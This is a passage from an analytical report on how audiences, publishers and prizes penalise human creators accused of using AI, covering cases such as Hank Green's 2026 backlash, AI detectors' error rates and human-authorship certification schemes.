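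The German publisher Rowohlt also cancelled its 2027 edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news post from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens reportedly lost her agent over allegations that she used AI to write *Wild Horse Country*. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she says her drafts and handwritten notes show that she wrote it herself.

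Most rejections over AI use never become news. Literary agent Emma Dries told the *Journal*, as cited by To Vima, that she had turned down a non-fiction writer who admitted using AI often, though only for inspiration. The writer already had other offers, and Dries expects the book to be published, perhaps without the AI use coming up again.

### Two literary prizes

Prizes also pay for creative work, and two faced accusations over AI in 2026 after their judges had chosen the winners. According to McLennan (2026) in *AJ Chronicles*, critics alleged that AI had written some of the winning entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Commonwealth Foundation asked the writers for drafts, outlines and other evidence of how they had worked, examined the material for a month and cleared them.

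The literary magazine *Granta*, which published the winning stories, ended its partnership with the prize, citing its "own editorial integrity", even though the writers had supplied better evidence than a detector score. This suggests that proof of human authorship may not restore an accused work's full value. The dispute was between the organisations behind the prize, so it doesn't show how readers felt about the stories.

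McLennan objects that the foundation investigated how the stories were made instead of asking again which were best. His objection would make sense if the prize paid only for a text, but most literary prizes also honour the writer, and the money is meant to help that writer produce more.

In October, the writer Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that the AI detector Pangram had classed almost all of "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, as AI-generated. The story had won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, worth about $13,000. Vara compared it with Kundizeza's earlier work and didn't find the same sentence patterns there. That is some further evidence of AI use, but writers change their style, and this story had been through a long edit. Kundizeza denies using AI, and the prize began a review.

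### Whether suspicion falls harder on Black writers

Ballard, Wolfe, Falade and Kundizeza are all Black. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) argues in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* that successful Black writers now face demands for proof that other writers don't, while publishers freely use AI for marketing copy and editing. She doesn't claim that race explains every accusation. Falade told *The Guardian* that people seem to assume a Black writer's successful work can't be their own, and that popular white writers have admitted using AI and are "still doing fine".

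There is some direct evidence of prejudice in the abuse Ballard received, which litlaughluv reports was openly racist and sexist and often unrelated to AI. In *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI*, Warner notes that the three books the press treated as publishing's first major AI scandals, *Shy Girl*, *Daggermouth* and *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, are all by writers of colour.

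Warner, who runs a publishing company, thinks these books also attracted attention because all three are genre fiction, which has a huge online readership that examines popular titles line by line. She points out that Wolfe's publisher stood by her, which counts against the idea that publishers always abandon accused Black writers. But withdrawing *Daggermouth* would have been expensive because Simon & Schuster had already printed and shipped it, whereas Macmillan had no finished books to pulp.

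For her investigation, Vara ran 25 earlier Caine Prize winners through the detector Pangram, which classed all of them as human-written. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten stories by African writers would clear all 25 only about 7% of the time, so a bias that large is unlikely, though this test could easily have missed a smaller one.

An unbiased detector wouldn't make the accusations fair, because people choose which books to test. Suppose 100 Black authors and 900 other authors each publish a novel, and one in ten authors in both groups used AI. If readers test 50 books from each group with a perfect detector, they will expose about five authors in each group, which is half of the Black authors who used AI but about 6% of the others who did.

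Chakrabarty's study avoided some of this problem by sampling ebooks at random. But a journalist then chose to write about *Daggermouth*, perhaps because it was the bestseller. To find out whether suspicion is unequal, researchers would need a record of every book that readers, agents and reporters had tested, including the ones that passed. A list of scandals leaves out the books that passed, and a list of only the scandals involving Black writers is even less useful for measuring their share of the total.

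Unequal suspicion would also distort the human premium. If readers doubt Black writers more readily, those writers lose more when nobody offers proof of authorship and have more to gain from a trusted certificate. They would also have to spend more time and money defending their work than authors whose work isn't questioned.

### A band and a video game

The Velvet Sundown, the AI-generated rock band, is a better test in one respect, because people could keep listening after they learned that AI was involved. Its songs appeared on Spotify in June 2025. Listeners soon noticed that the members had no past and that their photographs looked artificial. Deezer's software flagged the music as AI-generated, and in early July the band acknowledged on its Spotify page that AI had helped to compose and perform it.

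The band's monthly listeners rose from several hundred thousand in late June to more than a million by the time of the admission. The news coverage evidently didn't drive everyone away, but a monthly listener is anyone who has played at least one song in the past 28 days, so a person who read about the band and tried thirty seconds of a song can count the same as someone who played the album every day.

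Spotify could measure lasting demand by comparing how often existing listeners played the songs before and after the admission. It could also compare these listeners with fans of an equally new human band, since interest in most new music fades quickly.

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a paid role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, contained much less AI-made material. The Indie Game Awards named it Game of the Year and best debut in December 2025, then withdrew both prizes two days later. The organisers ban generative AI and said the studio had declared that it used none. Sandfall had used AI-generated images as temporary textures, and some were still in the game when it came out in April 2025. The studio replaced them within days.

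The studio had announced five million sales by October, so most of those buyers had chosen the game before the awards dispute. Some players had spotted the textures soon after launch, but probably few customers knew or cared about a handful of background images. The game had also won Game of the Year at the larger Game Awards a week before the withdrawal, which would have made any loss of sales hard to see.

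The case shows that the penalty for using AI can depend on whether a promise was broken as well as on how much AI was used. Replacing the textures fixed the game, but the studio's declaration was still false. Customers had bought a game written, drawn and scored overwhelmingly by people, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how they would treat one made mainly by AI.

### The cases side by side

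The size of the penalty had little to do with the strength of the evidence. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reports the clearest proof of AI use in a novel. In the third chapter of Lena McDonald's romance *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, readers found a note from a chatbot saying that it had rewritten the passage to resemble another author's style. Falade lost a seven-figure contract without any comparable proof. McDonald had no such contract to lose, but she was publicly embarrassed.

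| Work | What triggered suspicion | Quality of the evidence | Who imposed the main penalty | Sales or listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl* | Repetitive prose, a long video and a detector score of 78% | Fairly strong for AI text, weak on who added it | The publisher | About 1,800 UK print copies before withdrawal |
| *Daggermouth* | A detector score of about 60% in a study | Disputed, with no admission | Nobody withdrew it | Number one on release |
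| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | Doubts about the manuscript | Unclear, and the author says he has drafts | The agents, ending the deal | Never went on sale under the deal |
| Commonwealth prize stories | Allegations against some winners | The organisers accepted the writers' drafts and other records | *Granta* left the prize | No sales test |
| "The Blue Fighter" | A detector score and a comparison with earlier work | Stronger than a score alone, but disputed | The prize opened a review | No sales test |
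| *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* | A chatbot's note in the text | Very strong | Readers, through public criticism | Unknown |
| The Velvet Sundown | Artificial-looking photographs and members with no past | Conclusive after the admission | Critics, but Spotify kept the songs | Monthly listeners rose past a million |
| *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* | Textures, then the studio's confirmation | Conclusive, for a small amount of AI | The Indie Game Awards | Five million sales before the withdrawal |

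Organisations imposed the most expensive penalties, either before the work went on sale or without affecting its availability. Where people could still choose the work, the known figures show a large audience. But neither *Daggermouth* nor *Clair Obscur* offers a clean comparison of sales before and after buyers accepted that AI had played a major part, and listeners paid nothing extra to hear The Velvet Sundown.

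### Why scandals are a poor sample

Newspapers report a case when something dramatic happens, such as a cancelled contract. They have much less reason to report that readers accused a novel of being AI-made but people kept buying it. Suppose 100 books are suspected of being AI-made, and sales fall for ten of them. If reporters cover nine of those ten and nine of the other 90, sales will have fallen in half of the reported cases but in only a tenth of all cases.

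The sample also over-represents successful work. People don't make three-hour videos about novels with few readers, and a seven-figure deal attracts attention before the book is published. An AI-written book that sold badly because readers found it dull would not become a scandal. News coverage therefore makes AI work look more popular than it is on average, while the focus on cancellations makes the public look more hostile than it is. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

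These cases leave out AI-made works that nobody suspects. According to Entangled Text, the romance author Coral Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, and she advises other authors to keep quiet about their AI use. Warner's company asks authors to disclose AI use when they submit work, but she says people ignore the question or lie.

These cases are good evidence that publishers, agents and prize organisers highly value being able to vouch for a human author. They would therefore be likely to pay for reliable proof of human authorship, even if readers never paid more for it. The cases also show that an accusation alone doesn't necessarily make a popular book fail, particularly when fans trust its author more than the AI detector.

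These cases can't show how much less readers would pay. Measuring that would require a work that stayed on sale at the same price after convincing evidence of AI use came out, along with weekly sales figures for it and for similar works that had faced no accusation. Simon & Schuster could make that comparison for *Daggermouth*, but the result would still depend on how many buyers had heard the accusation and believed it. A short survey of people who bought the book before or after the article could help estimate that number.

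## Why approval reverses when a creator with a following uses AI

H. M. Wolfe's fans defended her against an AI detector. Hank Green's fans had trusted him for much longer, but in the summer of 2026 many of them turned against him over four words that he says he made up on the spot.

Green is an American science communicator and novelist who has made YouTube videos with his brother, the novelist John Green, since 2007. The brothers founded Complexly, the company behind the educational channels SciShow and Crash Course. Their fans call themselves nerdfighters and have a forum on Reddit. According to YouTube's profile of Green, fans count the days since he last started something new, and the count rarely gets high. People follow Green for himself as much as for his subjects, so his case is a good test of the idea that audiences pay for a person and an implied promise.

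### Four words in a video

On 22 July 2026, Green posted a video about stars with a graphic showing how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. The graphic was clearly AI-generated and its maths was wrong. He apologised, said he had found it online while in a rush, and cut it from the video, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026).

A week later he posted a question-and-answer video with another creator, SoupyTime. In an insert about what a word is, he said "I appreciate the pushback" mid-sentence. Chatbots often say this when a user corrects them, so many viewers concluded that he had left a chatbot's reply in his script and read it aloud. A Canadian politician had done something similar days before.

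Green replied on X that the line was an ad-lib addressed to SoupyTime. But he also said he had used ChatGPT for research, had relied too much on "generated notes", and could see why the video had an "AI feel". That explanation was poorly received, and he deleted it. By 1 August he had posted a long apology on the fans' Reddit forum. *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying he had relied too heavily on AI for research, including finding papers. He thought his words had still been his own, but he had been working so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me".

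He said he would make fewer videos for his personal channel and pause two daily puzzle games, Smush and 4×3. On 7 August he published a personal AI policy, which UTS (2026) reproduces. He pledged that AI would not write, edit or outline any part of a script, that the thesis of every video would come from a human, and that no images or music would be AI-generated. He also pledged never to trust a chatbot's output as a source and to link to primary sources in his educational videos. The policy doesn't stop him from asking a chatbot to find papers, the use he had apologised for.

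Nobody has shown that AI wrote the line. UTS states as fact that Green read out AI phrasing left in his script, but he denies it, and four common words can't prove it. Daphne Ippolito, who researches language software at Carnegie Mellon University, told Randolph that people who rely heavily on AI start to talk like it. Green may have improvised a line that sounded like ChatGPT because he had been reading so much of its output. *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes a journalist who thought this would be "probably worse" than lying about the script.

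Pearl (2026) reported in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that many of the replies to Green's apology were supportive. But one called the affair "disgusting" and predicted that it would set science communication back years. Most of the negative replies were less certain. One person wrote that AI might have valid uses, but that the community the brothers had built over 20 years would never accept it.

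### Did he lose his audience?

The published figures don't show whether Green's personal channel gained or lost subscribers after the video. Cobb (2026), in *Creators and Platforms Are Grappling With AI Usage in Real Time*, gave the channel 3.2 million subscribers on 5 August, a week after the video, and UTS put it at "more than 3 million" on 27 August. Both figures could be right whether the channel gained or lost 100,000 subscribers between those dates. Neither source gives a count from before the video.

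Even a precise subscriber count would be weak evidence about spending, because subscribing to a YouTube channel is free and people who have lost interest often don't unsubscribe. Total views for August would also be misleading, because Green had decided to post less. Views per video would be better, and cancelled memberships or donations better still, because people who cancel give up something they had been paying for.

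The size of the audience also makes online anger hard to interpret. If one in a thousand of Green's subscribers had complained, that would have been 3,200 people, enough to fill a forum for days. YouTube shows the subscriber count for a channel of that size in steps of 10,000, so the public count might not have changed even if all of them had unsubscribed.

Commentators who disapproved of what Green had done still expected his career to recover. Plagiarism Today predicted that the controversy would barely affect it. Donaldson (2026), in *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There*, doubted that he would lose any business but thought it would be almost impossible for people to trust him again. If both of her predictions are right, a creator can lose trust without losing income, even when their work depends on trust.

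Other creators and the companies that work with them reacted quickly, and by late August they were reconsidering their own use of AI, according to *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026). Businesses may change what they pay for before audiences do, as with the publishers and agents who dropped accused books.

### Creators who used AI openly

In June 2023 Paul McCartney told the BBC that AI had helped make one last Beatles record. Software had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home recording. Some fans worried they would hear an artificial Lennon, and McCartney explained later that month that nothing on the record was synthetic. "Now and Then" came out in November, reached number one in Britain and won a Grammy in 2025.

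Beatles fans knew about the AI months before they could buy the record, and the AI gave them more of the person they wanted to hear. The song is therefore good evidence that the word "AI" alone doesn't drive away a devoted audience, though it does little to show how the same fans would receive a song with a generated vocal. Some people would hardly count this kind of software as AI. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes how the trade paper Deadline drew complaints for a headline implying that the director Gregg Araki had used AI, when the tool was audio processing that predates chatbots.

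James Frey is a closer comparison for writers. According to Donaldson, he used AI in his latest book and "didn't lose a dime", but she gives no sales figures, so this is only her impression. Frey is also an unusual case because he admitted in 2006 that he had invented parts of his bestselling memoir, and people who still buy his books presumably accept that.

Joe Hanson, the PBS presenter, has used AI in much the same way as Green. He told Randolph that it helped him work through complicated topics. Hanson volunteered this in an interview about professional standards, while Green admitted his own AI use after viewers had accused him of something else. Hanson's interview came out on 8 August, at the height of the argument about Green, so his viewers' response would be worth studying. If they objected to using AI for research at all, he should have faced similar anger, on a smaller scale.

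### Five explanations

The anger at Green has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. They lead to different predictions about other creators and about what happens next.

| Why people turn on a creator | What should happen if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| The creator broke a promise | Creators who are open from the start lose little, and a clear new promise wins people back |
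| The work seems to have taken less effort | Anger grows with the amount of work AI replaced |
| People think using AI is wrong | They object to open use as well, and even to creators who only promote AI |
| Fans are enforcing a rule of their group | The same use causes anger in one community and none in another, and people criticise in public but keep watching |
| Publicity brings in outside critics | Hostility rises with press coverage, while regular viewers behave as before |

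The promise explanation depends on what Green had promised. Digiday quotes him as saying that any words ChatGPT wrote in a script would be "a failure of the policy". By that standard he did nothing wrong if he wrote the line himself, because research notes aren't words in a script. But Hanson says people come to science presenters for "a trusted interpreter" of difficult subjects, and interpreting includes deciding what to read and what matters in it. Green seems to have agreed, because he wrote that relying on AI had taken away his freedom to find his own way into a topic.

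His earlier attacks on AI probably made the breach look worse. Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* describes a video in which he asked for a single reason Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, should exist. Viewers could reasonably have inferred that he didn't use AI in his own work, although he had never said so. Plagiarism Today attributes the backlash mainly to the mismatch between his AI use and his image. It adds that some audiences expect creators to use AI and would be more upset if they didn't.

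Plagiarism Today also reports that the policy video more or less ended the controversy, though fans remained divided. This is modest support for the promise explanation, because the policy gave fans a guarantee about his words and ideas even though he didn't give up AI altogether. The support is only modest because news stories also fade after ten days without any promise.

Effort explains less of the reversal. Green had taken on too much, and Lindsay reads the whole affair as a story about burnout. AI seems to have let him make more videos rather than work shorter hours, and a journalist quoted by Axios pointed out that these were exactly the productivity gains AI companies advertise. If viewers valued his total hours of work, they had little to complain about. They may instead care how much attention went into each video, in which case slowing down was the right remedy. The AI graphic fits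 this explanation better than the ad-lib does, because anyone who had checked the sums would have noticed the mistake.

The best evidence for a moral objection comes from creators who hadn't been accused of using AI in their work, so a broken promise about authorship can't explain the criticism they received. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited influencers to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) reports that critics attacked those who went for promoting a company whose technology they blamed for environmental damage, lost jobs and too much corporate power. But Axios also notes that audiences were tired of influencers and annoyed by displays of wealth, so a free holiday from an oil company or a fashion brand might have drawn criticism too.

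The same article cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which half of American consumers said they preferred brands that don't use generative AI in advertising and other public messages. Few people believe that an advertisement is one person's heartfelt work, so this also looks like an objection to AI itself. But this is a stated preference, and some respondents may have found AI advertisements ugly. A strong moral objection should also have hurt "Now and Then", unless people object only to AI that generates new material.

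A group rule can look much like a moral objection because the people enforcing it say that AI is wrong, but their objection depends on who is using it. A nerdfighter who ignores AI-written captions from a stranger may object when Green uses ChatGPT, because Green represents the group. The commenter who said the community would never accept AI, whether or not it had valid uses, was stating such a rule. Green deferred to the group in his reply, writing that he and his readers probably disagreed about AI, but that his audience was "more likely to be right than I am".

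Creators also enforce rules on each other. Adam Ragusea, a YouTuber with more than 2.5 million subscribers, used the incident to ask what professional standards people like him and Green should follow. UTS compares the incident with that of Johnny Harris, a former Vox journalist whose videos several other YouTubers publicly fact-checked. Harris responded by changing his practices and linking to his sources, and linking to sources is also the last point of Green's policy. Harris's critics weren't complaining about AI, so some of what happened to Green would probably have happened after any lapse by a trusted presenter.

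In 2025, knitters complained about how SciShow had presented their craft, and Green and the channel apologised. Plagiarism Today says that most people accepted the mistake as human error, though Daily Dot found many commenters unconvinced by Green's apology. After his admission in 2026, some people asked whether AI had written the knitting episode, and Green said it hadn't. Suspicion of AI can therefore lower the value of work that people have already watched and forgiven, which an ordinary mistake rarely does.

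Viewers noticed the phrase before reporters did, so publicity can't have started the backlash, but it did make it bigger. Lindsay points out that Green is just well known enough outside his fanbase to interest the general public, and that some headlines claimed he had confessed to an addiction, which he never did. A creator with 5,000 devoted followers could make the same admission and get a reaction only from those followers.

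Green's case best fits the explanations of a broken promise and a group rule, with publicity amplifying the reaction. The retreat is the clearest sign that people also object on moral grounds, apart from any broken promise or group rule. None of these cases shows how much any of the five reasons reduces a creator's sales.

### The same audience or a different one

Approval can appear to collapse without anyone changing their mind, so the people behind a "fan revolt" in the headlines may not have approved of Green in the first place. Suppose 1,000 regular viewers usually comment on a creator's videos, 900 of them kindly. A scandal then brings in 4,000 newcomers, 3,000 of them hostile and 1,000 friendly. If the regulars comment as before, the share of friendly comments falls from 90% to 38%.

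Donaldson, one such newcomer, writes that the news depressed her even though she isn't a fan of the brothers' channel. Her criticism may be fair, but she wasn't watching their videos, so the channel doesn't lose her as a viewer. A creator who changes course to satisfy people like her gains nothing from them and may annoy viewers who were content.

The same people may also have been there all along, with no reason to speak until then. WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy* says that Green disappointed "the AI-skeptics in his fanbase". These viewers disliked AI both before July and in August, but their opinion of Green changed. Other viewers had no objection to AI and may have thought no less of him, so an average rating would describe neither group well.

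Benn Jordan, a musician with a popular YouTube channel, writes in *Not Everything is AI Art* that every video he has posted for the last couple of years has drawn comments shaming him for using AI artwork. As his title suggests, he thinks the accusers see AI where there is none. If offended viewers simply left, the comments should have stopped after a few videos. Either the accusers disapprove and keep watching, or new ones keep arriving. In neither case would his audience steadily shrink.

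Researchers wouldn't need Green's help to find out which of these happened to him. They could check how many of the people who criticised him on the nerdfighters' forum after 29 July had posted there before. Many fans read forums without posting, so the check would overstate the number of outsiders, but it would still separate long-standing members from accounts that first posted when the news stories appeared. Comparing what the long-standing members wrote before and after that date would show whether they had changed their minds.

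Green could learn more from the figures YouTube gives channel owners, which separate new viewers from returning ones. If returning viewers watched as much of his September videos as of his June ones, the revolt consisted mostly of complaints. If they watched less, he would still need to find out whether they minded the AI or were bored by a month of argument about it.

### Fame, familiarity and timing

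Experiments could separate some of these causes by varying how famous a creator is, how well the audience knows them and when they admit to using AI. The label experiments partly address fame. Porter and Machery put famous poets' names on poems, and Abel and Johnson gave readers a short biography of an acclaimed writer. But both studies compared a human author with AI, so neither shows whether readers mind more when a favourite author turns out to have used AI.

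Fame and familiarity are easy to confuse. Millions of people know a film star's name without feeling any attachment, while a local podcaster may have only 300 listeners who have heard every episode. Green has both kinds of audience. The podcaster's listeners should react more strongly than the film star's casual admirers if attachment to the person causes the anger, but the star should face the stronger backlash if publicity causes it.

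The main evidence on timing is Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust falls further when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when that person discloses it. Green's case fits neither category neatly. Viewers accused him of reading out an AI script, which he denied, and he then admitted to something they hadn't discovered. He may have suffered the penalties for both exposure and disclosure. Axios argues that neither disclosure nor denial now protects a creator. The Beatles record suggests that early disclosure can protect one, at least when the AI does something fans want.

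A creator with paying members could directly test how they react to news of AI use by telling them at different times. Suppose a podcaster with 5,000 members plans to start using AI for research. She tells a random half before the first such episode and the other half a month later, and counts cancellations in between. If 3% of members normally leave in a month, about 75 of the 2,500 who haven't been told should cancel. If 125 of those who were told cancel, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and she could estimate that the news led about 50 more members to leave.

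A practical weakness of this test is that members talk to each other, so the news would probably reach the second half within days. The test also measures what a creator loses by disclosing AI use, not by being caught hiding it, and no honest creator could set up the second situation. To study that, researchers have to wait for real cases and hope that the creator keeps good records and agrees to share them.

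## Whether human authorship can be verified, and at what cost

Hank Green's fans had watched him for nearly 20 years when he published his AI policy, so they had some idea how far to trust it. A shopper looking at a stranger's first novel has no such history with the author, and she can't tell from reading the book whether a human wrote it. A certificate can help her only if she has some reason to believe it.

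### Signed promises

The Authors Guild licenses its "Human Authored" mark one title at a time. The author signs an agreement that people wrote all but a minimal amount of the text, receives a registration number and can then print the mark on the cover. Anyone can look up the title in a public database. In March 2026 the Guild opened the scheme, previously limited to members, to all authors who publish books in the United States. Members pay nothing, other authors pay $10 a title, and publishers can buy licences in bulk.

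Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, acknowledged in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) that the Guild doesn't examine manuscripts for AI text. Non-members must prove their identity to an outside firm, and authors need permission to register more than ten titles a year. That limit would obstruct someone as prolific as Coral Hart, but not someone who generates a novel with AI every two months.

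A signed promise shows that an identifiable person has accepted the legal risk of lying. The Guild can sue a false claimant for breach of contract and trademark infringement. It can also require the author to tell distributors and customers about a book that breaks the rules, according to *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams. Rasenberger defends the scheme in a reply that Friedman printed in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*. She puts the possible liability at hundreds of thousands of dollars and argues that much of the economy relies on contracts of this kind.

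Publishers rely on similar promises when they buy a book, but they usually work with an author for months and can hold back later payments. The Guild may never hear from an author again after receiving the form. And Hachette's rule requiring authors to disclose AI use didn't keep *Shy Girl* out of British shops.

Enforcement costs far more than registration. Rasenberger told Friedman that a lawsuit would cost at least six figures, and that checking a non-member's identity costs about $2. That leaves about $8 of each $10 fee, so the Guild would need about 12,500 paid registrations to fund one $100,000 case, before paying for staff or software. In March 2026 the register held about 5,000 titles by some 3,000 authors, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, and those authors were members who had paid no fee. The Guild will probably have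 to rely mostly on warning letters and requests to Amazon.

No proven misuse of the Guild's mark seems to have become public. That may be because authors are honest, or because nobody can catch the ones who aren't. People have made false claims elsewhere. Writer Beware recalls a cover artist who falsely swore that the art for *Bob the Wizard* was made without AI. The studio behind *Clair Obscur* also wrongly told the Indie Game Awards that it had used none.

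Honest authors can also make false promises without knowing it. One reader of Friedman's article asked how a novelist who has worked on a manuscript for years could be sure that a chatbot never fixed a paragraph, or that an early editor never used one. Mia Ballard says something like this happened to her. Friedman worries more about working authors who play down their AI use than about scammers. After talking to small presses that run their authors' work through the detector Pangram, she guessed that the share of books with some AI text was approaching 25% to 50%, particularly in non-fiction.

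Writer Beware's main objection is that the public will mistake an author's promise for an inspection of the work. Literary Hub made almost that mistake when it told readers that authors submit their work for third-party verification, although the outside firm checks only the author's identity.

Supporters reply that a promise is worth something in itself. Degen (2026), who helped set up the Canadian version of the scheme, says in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that he has years of drafts of his mystery novel but does not want to take part in proving himself human, so he is giving readers his word. That may be enough for readers who know him, but they have the least need for a certificate.

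### The same logo under different rules

The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, began offering the Human Authored logo in March 2026, and The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. Both limit it to members and to books published since 2020. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that the British register had more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by 10 September. Degen reports nearly 100 Canadian registrations by the morning after the launch.

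The three organisations promise readers different things. The Authors Guild accepts AI tools that correct single words but not ones that rewrite sentences. It allows AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level", and says that using it to develop plot or characters goes against the spirit of the mark. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* allows AI for outlining and brainstorming without that restriction. The British scheme permits AI for "any purposes other than generating text". Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, calls this "deeply disturbing" because it lets writers use AI to plan a novel.

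So a novelist who had a chatbot invent her plot, then wrote every sentence herself, could probably use the logo in London or Toronto but would be going against the Guild's guidance in New York. The Guild's rules were looser when it opened the scheme in March, and certificates don't expire, so older and newer American books may also have met different standards, though shoppers see the same logo in every case.

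### Checks by publishers

Books By People, which started in Britain in 2025, certifies what it calls "organic literature". Its definition, quoted by Rare Book Monthly, requires structure, voice and character development to come from the author, and allows AI for spelling or formatting. This is stricter about using AI for planning than the rules of any of the writers' associations.

Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes how the organisation certifies books. A publisher answers questions about its practices and AI policy, then becomes a member. For each title, reviewers look at accounts of how the book was created, the manuscript's history and what the organisation calls "signature analysis". A certified book gets a QR code that leads to a public directory, and the publisher can include the certificate in the data it sends to shops. The UK's Intellectual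 Property Office has approved the scheme's regulations, but that approval is not a test of whether the reviewers can spot an AI-written book.

A review like this can show that somebody other than the author checked how the book was written. An editor who saw three drafts change in response to her notes knows things about the writing process that a stranger can't learn from the finished text. But everyone involved gains from a favourable answer. The publisher wants to sell the book, and the certifier depends on members' fees, which rise with the number of titles, according to Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher*. A certifier that rejected many books could lose customers. Publishing its rejection rate would help show that it does reject some.

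The scheme is also designed around publishers, but much of the AI text in fiction is in self-published ebooks, whose authors often have no publisher to vouch for them.

### Detectors

Friedman thinks a certificate without independent checking isn't meaningful. The obvious independent check is an AI detector, because it doesn't depend on the writer's honesty or records. A service called Verify My Writing already scans manuscripts with the detector Pangram and offers a "certified human written" seal for a score of at least 95 out of 100. Writer Beware reports that a scan costs up to $90, plus $10 to download certificates.

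The best detectors are now much better than their reputation. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram was the only one of four tools that could keep false positives to half a percent without losing accuracy. But the audit was done in 2025 on the AI models of the time, and detectors can still miss text from specially trained models. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, issued in October 2026, still calls detectors "imperfect" and says many authors fear being wrongly accused.

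The chance that a flagged book is AI-written depends on how common AI-written books are among those tested. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 books, a detector catches 95% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| | If 20% of books are AI-written | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written books flagged | 190 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
| Human-written books flagged | 8 of 800 | about 10 of 980 |
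| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 34% |
| Share of passes that are AI-written | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but about one flag in 25 is wrong in the first and one in three in the second. The first column is close to the self-published fiction that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied. A publisher whose authors rarely use AI is closer to the second, and should treat a flag as a reason to ask for drafts. If it cancelled contracts on flags alone, about a third of the cancellations would punish innocent authors.

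The bottom row matters more to a certifier, who vouches for the books that pass. On these figures, nearly 99% of those books are human-written even when a fifth of all books aren't, so a detector's result is better evidence for certifying a book than for accusing someone of using AI.

People who want a false certificate can test a book privately and apply only if it passes, so their applications won't be a random sample of AI-written books. If all 200 AI-written books in the first column got through, a fifth of the certified books would be AI-written. A detector that works well for measuring a market can therefore do worse at certifying books, because sellers have a reason to beat it only when certification depends on the result.

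Verification can also harm honest authors by wrongly refusing their books. At a 1% error rate, the Guild would have refused about 50 of the 5,000 human-written books it had registered by March, and their authors might have found it hard to keep the refusals quiet. Appeals based on drafts could reverse most of these refusals, but would require someone to read the drafts.

### Drafts, recordings and signed files

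Evidence of the creative process can show that a work grew over time, with false starts and corrections. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, suggests that a writer can put together a basic record of this process in 20 minutes.

Getting anyone to accept evidence of human authorship is harder than producing it. Jerry Falade's drafts and messages didn't save his book deal. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that he had no tribunal to show them to and no agreed standard of proof to meet. The Commonwealth prize's organisers spent a month examining drafts, but one of their partners still left.

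Examining a record also takes a skilled reviewer's time. If a reviewer spent five hours on each novel at an assumed $40 an hour, the check would cost $200, 20 times the Guild's fee. Drafts can also be misleading. A developer who commented on Friedman's article warned that people can fake revisions, while an honest author who writes by hand, or saves over the same file every day, may have little evidence of their work.

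That developer is selling an alternative, WritersLogic, which records the pattern of someone's writing throughout a project. It stores only a coded fingerprint of the text, so nobody else has to read the drafts. Such a record can be good evidence that a person typed a novel over 14 months, but it can't show whether she composed the sentences herself or copied them from another screen.

Video has the same limit for prose, but it works better for painting or playing an instrument, where the skill is in movements a camera can record. The Bangladesh survey found that video also appeals to audiences.

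The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has developed a standard for signed histories of picture, sound and video files.

1. A camera or editing program that follows the standard writes a record of how it created or changed the file.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the record and code with a secret key.
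3. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If somebody has altered the file since, the code no longer fits.

A valid signature shows which device or program produced the record and that nobody has changed the file since. For a news photograph, that is most of what a reader wants to know. It is much less informative for an illustration, because a program can accurately record that someone imported an image without any record of who or what made it. For a novel, the standard provides almost no evidence beyond what a dated draft would. Creators with compatible equipment pay little or nothing extra. Many files will still have no history, because older tools don't write one and some websites remove it on upload, so a missing history is not evidence that AI was used.

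### "Human-first" music

Some musicians and record labels have begun to describe their releases as "human-first". In a guest article for Hypebot, *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu of the music company HeartMuLa argues that the phrase is useless as a signal because it has no agreed definition or register, and anyone can add it to a cover. She expects it to become less trustworthy as it becomes more valuable, because people have more reason to use it falsely if it helps sell records.

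Zhu wants a neutral body to define the term, as the Open Source Initiative does for open-source software. Companies such as DistroKid and TuneCore, which deliver music to streaming services, would then ask about AI on their upload forms. The questions would have to be specific, since "AI was involved" covers both a program that balances the final sound and a synthetic lead singer. Anyone who lied would breach their contract and could lose their account.

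This would cost very little, because nearly every independent release already passes through one of these forms. The answers would still only be promises, but streaming services could make lying riskier by comparing them with their own scans. Zhu says no detector is worth trusting, but Deezer already runs one on every upload. If it flagged a track whose maker had declared it human-made, that would at least be a good reason to ask questions.

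### Whether certificates change what people buy

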